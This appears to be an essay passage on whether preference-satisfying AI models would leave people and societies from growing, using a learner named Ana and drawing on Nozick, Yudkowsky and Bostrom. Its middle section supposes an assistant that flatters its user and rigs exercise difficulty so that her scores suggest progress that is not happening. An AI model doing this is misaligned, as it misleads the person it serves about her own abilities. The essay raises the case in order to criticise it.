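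When growth is a by-product, it is also hard to know who deserves credit for it. In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, Elster calls it an intellectual fallacy to see such a state and assume that somebody brought it about on purpose. If Ana becomes more at ease during a year with her assistant, its developers may well advertise the change, although the altos were responsible for most of it.

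### Winning without getting better

For an assistant told to help people grow, making them feel that they are growing is easier than helping them do it. The simplest way is to praise them. The assistant can also give them exercises they can already do and tell them every week that they have reached a new level.

Adjusting the difficulty of exercises can mislead her even when the assistant means well. Suppose her chance of getting an exercise right is

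1/(1 + e^(d − a)),

where a is her ability and d is the difficulty of the exercise. If the assistant always sets d at 1.4 below a, she will get about 80 per cent right. When her ability rises from 3 to 5, the difficulty rises from 1.6 to 3.6 and she still gets 80 per cent right. If her ability falls from 5 to 3, the difficulty falls with it, and again she gets 80 per cent right. Her score shows how well the assistant has matched the exercises to her, and tells her nothing about whether her Portuguese is improving. If the assistant set d at 4 below a, she would win 98 per cent of the time for the rest of her life.

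Good teachers also adjust the difficulty, but to find out whether she was improving, Ana would need something that didn't adjust, such as a fixed-difficulty test taken without help at the beginning and end of the year. Her friends would do almost as well if they didn't slow down for her.

In *High Challenge* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, imagines where the wish for easy victories might lead. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games. The games take effort, so programs help with the hard parts. Making a game difficult and then writing another program to make it easier seems wasteful, so designers make the games easier. Eventually people stare forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky argues that a race is worth running only if the other runners are real, the runner can lose, and nobody has arranged the result.

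### Being able and feeling able

A person who wanted only to feel able would not mind rigged exercises. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) tests whether people want more than that feeling by imagining a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, and the machine gives them only the experience of doing and being so.

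He returned to the subject in 1989 with an example that does not involve a tank. An artist takes pride in his work, but the critics and friends who praise it are only pretending and snicker behind his back. He never finds out. Few parents would want such a life for their children, however happy it felt. The artist enjoys the praise because he thinks it is sincere, and he wants it to actually be sincere.

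Ana's wish has the same structure. Believing that she speaks Portuguese well would please her because she wants to speak it well. If she learned that the assistant had been lowering the difficulty for a year, having enjoyed the feeling wouldn't console her. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine* gives the similar example of someone who solves a puzzle in a dream and wakes to find it unsolved.

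Some philosophers think experiences matter more than Nozick allows. Kraut (2024) suggests that a sense of accomplishment, rather than accomplishment itself, is among the things that make a life go well, since a sleeping person has at best a small share of such goods. On that view, a year of rigged exercises might do Ana as much good as a year of real ones, if they felt the same. But this doesn't help someone defending a preference-satisfying AI, because Ana wants to be able to speak, and rigged exercises wouldn't satisfy that preference even if Kraut were right about what is good for her.

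Some people who say they want to grow mainly want to feel more confident, and an assistant could satisfy them with praise. Nozick would still object, because he thinks contact with reality matters whether or not people desire it. Someone who defends preference-satisfying AI by appealing to people's wish to improve themselves can't use that part of his argument, since it relies on a standard other than what people want.

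Nozick also considers a "transformation machine", which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be. It would give Ana real fluency without any practice. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), the philosopher explains why nobody can yet download a language. A device would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until then, people usually have to practise a skill to acquire it, so an assistant that took Ana's wish seriously would have to get her to practise even if she cared only about the result.

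### Making the challenge attractive

So far, Ana's assistant has had to choose between her evening request and her wish to learn. A very capable assistant might avoid that choice by finding practice she would want to do, so that her momentary want and her aspiration agreed.

On the figures used earlier, an evening's practice is worth −2 to Ana when she has to choose, so she asks for a finished message. Now suppose the assistant tells her a detective story in Portuguese in which she has to question the suspects herself. She wants to know who did it, and the evening gives her 3 worth of pleasure while she practises. Present bias does not shrink a pleasure she has tonight, so the sum becomes

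0.5 × 16 − 10 + 3 = 1,

and she practises. Any pleasure above 2 would be enough. She needs no rule to bind her, and the assistant needs no theory about which of her desires has more authority.

This is the best answer to the charge of stagnation, and much of Yudkowsky's work on "fun theory" supports it. He proposes that designers of a good future clear away low-quality work to make room for high-quality work. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the theory, adds that people should become stronger over time and do interesting things with their own brains and bodies. An AI that served people this way would leave them far more accomplished than they are now.

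But an assistant powerful enough to make verbs attractive could make almost anything attractive. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky quotes Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer has a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was passionate about mathematics and proved several important new theorems. Peer's momentary wants and his ambitions agree perfectly in both periods, but he was developing his mind when he did mathematics and probably wasn't after the first few thousand table legs.

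Somebody therefore has to decide which challenges are worth making attractive. Ana has decided on Portuguese, so the assistant can start from that. The assistant would have to choose for a person with no aim, or for the part of Ana's wish that she can't yet specify. Yudkowsky is wary of altering people's minds, as a program like Peer's would alter Ana's, and advises changing their surroundings first, which a detective story does.

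### Challenges set by a caretaker

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines the extreme case, a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose because AI does everything better. In the Clearer Thinking conversation *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he suggests that people could still give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, and a golfer could put it there by hand, but the aim of golf includes the rule that only a club may move the ball. People in his utopia could likewise adopt aims that they had to achieve by their own efforts. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, which has the same title, Bostrom also expects AI to design absorbing tasks for them.

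Artificial challenges can produce real abilities. Chess players become better at chess although nothing depends on the game, and pilots learn in simulators. If development means only gaining skill, a caretaker with enough imagination could supply it indefinitely.

If a caretaker also guarantees the outcome, your own effort may make no difference to it. *Free to Optimize*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes an AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it hands you $250. If it had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your effort didn't change the total, even though you seem to have done nearly all the work. A second AI gives you a million dollars regardless and lets you keep whatever you earn on top of that.

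| What the AI does | If you work | If you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up the total to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives you 4,000 times as much, yet one of the voices in Yudkowsky's essay argues that it interferes less, because every dollar you earn adds to the total. Another voice finds it odd to care how an AI decided on a gift of $250 when the gift is the same either way. But how the AI decided matters a good deal to someone trying to grow. If Ana goes to dinner with her Portuguese friends wearing an earpiece, and the assistant whispers exactly as many words as she needs for the evening to go well, the dinner will succeed whether she has practised for three years or not at all, so the dinner gives her no reason to practise. A card with fifty phrases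 on it would also help her, but the rest of the evening would depend on her.

Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI should improve the rules people live under, keep those rules stable and simple enough to understand, and then stop intervening. That would suit a language learner, but it would be much harder to accept when a person was in serious danger.

Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* takes up that problem. Some climbers may feel that Everest counts only if they could die on it. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without rescue machines. The reviewer asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse there and shouts that they regret the choice and want to be saved. Ana can wait until morning to cancel her rule against finished messages, but the climber may be dead by then. A caretaker that rescues the climber removes the risk they came for, but refusing means letting them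 die even though they now desperately want to be saved.

Few people need to risk death to develop, and smaller stakes may survive in a world run by machines. Bostrom points out that if someone you care about wants you to do a thing yourself, you have a real purpose that no machine can fulfil for you. He admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey", and the review finds such arrangements gimmicky when people set them up only to give each other something to do. They are less gimmicky when the preference already exists. Ana's friend may prefer a clumsy message from Ana to a perfect one from her assistant, just as a couple would be disappointed to learn that a machine had written the speech at their wedding. This preference gives Ana a reason to learn, one that her assistant did not invent, though it will fade if her friend stops caring who writes the messages.

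Even real stakes may feel less serious when an easy way out is always available. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they never take it. Ana may write the message herself and still think, at the third verb, that she is only doing it the slow way.

Games and friendly messages also give people little practice in taking responsibility for serious decisions. *Amputation of Destiny* makes this complaint about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where superintelligent Minds run everything and give people whatever they ask for. The people play complicated games, but the results don't last, and Yudkowsky notices that they don't seem to get any wiser or cleverer in four hundred years of life. The Culture is fictional, so it can't prove that people would turn out this way. Still, it is hard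 to see how someone would learn to govern a city if a better governor corrected every mistake before it did any harm. The caretaker could leave some mistakes uncorrected, but other people would then suffer the consequences.

### People who grow in a society that does not

Even if everyone in such a world kept developing, humanity as a whole might not, because most desires for self-improvement concern a person's own life. Someone may want to speak Portuguese or play the cello, but neither wish is about what people will know or how they will live in a hundred years.

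In an imaginary country where everyone is born with no skill, gains one point of skill a year and dies at 80, each person improves every year of their life. If there are equal numbers of people at every age, average skill is about 40 points this year and will still be about 40 in a century. The cellists play the same music their grandparents played, the mathematicians learn proofs that their AI assistants have known for decades, and nobody has changed the courts or the constitution since the assistants arrived. An AI could satisfy every wish for self-improvement in this country while the country's ideas and institutions stayed the same.

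The society in the example may seem stable and cultivated, but if its people stopped growing while they could still improve, they may be living under unjust laws that nobody has bothered to question. Bostrom, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suggests that life after all further growth had become impossible could be like "a living kaleidoscope", forever forming new patterns within fixed limits. That is a fair answer to the fear of boredom, but it is less reassuring when improvement is still possible.

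Defenders of the reply can point out that some people also want to contribute to something larger than themselves. A scientist may want to discover what nobody knew, and a campaigner may want to change the law. An AI that honoured these preferences would have to leave people room to do these things, and a society may not need many such people to change. The people of Banks's Culture have the same motive. The one desire they can't satisfy at home is "the urge not to feel useless", so they help less advanced civilisations.

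Wanting to contribute is easy to confuse with wanting a good result. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed wished above all for progress on problems such as disease and poverty. Someone who wants malaria to end should be delighted if an AI ends it soon. Yudkowsky agrees that someone who has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years should accept one from an alien superintelligence if it offers. Only people who want to help end a disease themselves lose anything, and their loss can't justify leaving patients ill. The case for giving a problem to whoever can solve it fastest gets stronger as the problem gets more urgent.

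The tasks left for people may be too slight to satisfy those who want to be needed. Yudkowsky thinks that little roles any Mind could do better "in a flash" would not give the Culture's people a purpose. Bostrom suggests that people might leave some mysteries unsolved, like a rare champagne saved for a special occasion. If the AI already has the answers, people who work them out develop their own minds but don't add to what anyone can look up. If it doesn't, those waiting for a cure may object to the delay. According to Hammerton, Bostrom also replies that a life can have meaning through love and appreciation of what is good, without producing anything. He may be right about meaning, but people who only appreciated what they had would not improve their institutions.

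Institutions are a more promising field for contributors than science, because an AI can't settle every political question with more knowledge. Whether a climber may give up the right to be rescued depends partly on what kind of society people want to live in, and they could learn a great deal by arguing about it and living with the result. Serving each person's wishes separately would not be enough to make this happen. Ana's assistant can help her write a proposal for a new law, but her neighbour would rather practise the cello, so his assistant may never mention the proposal to him.
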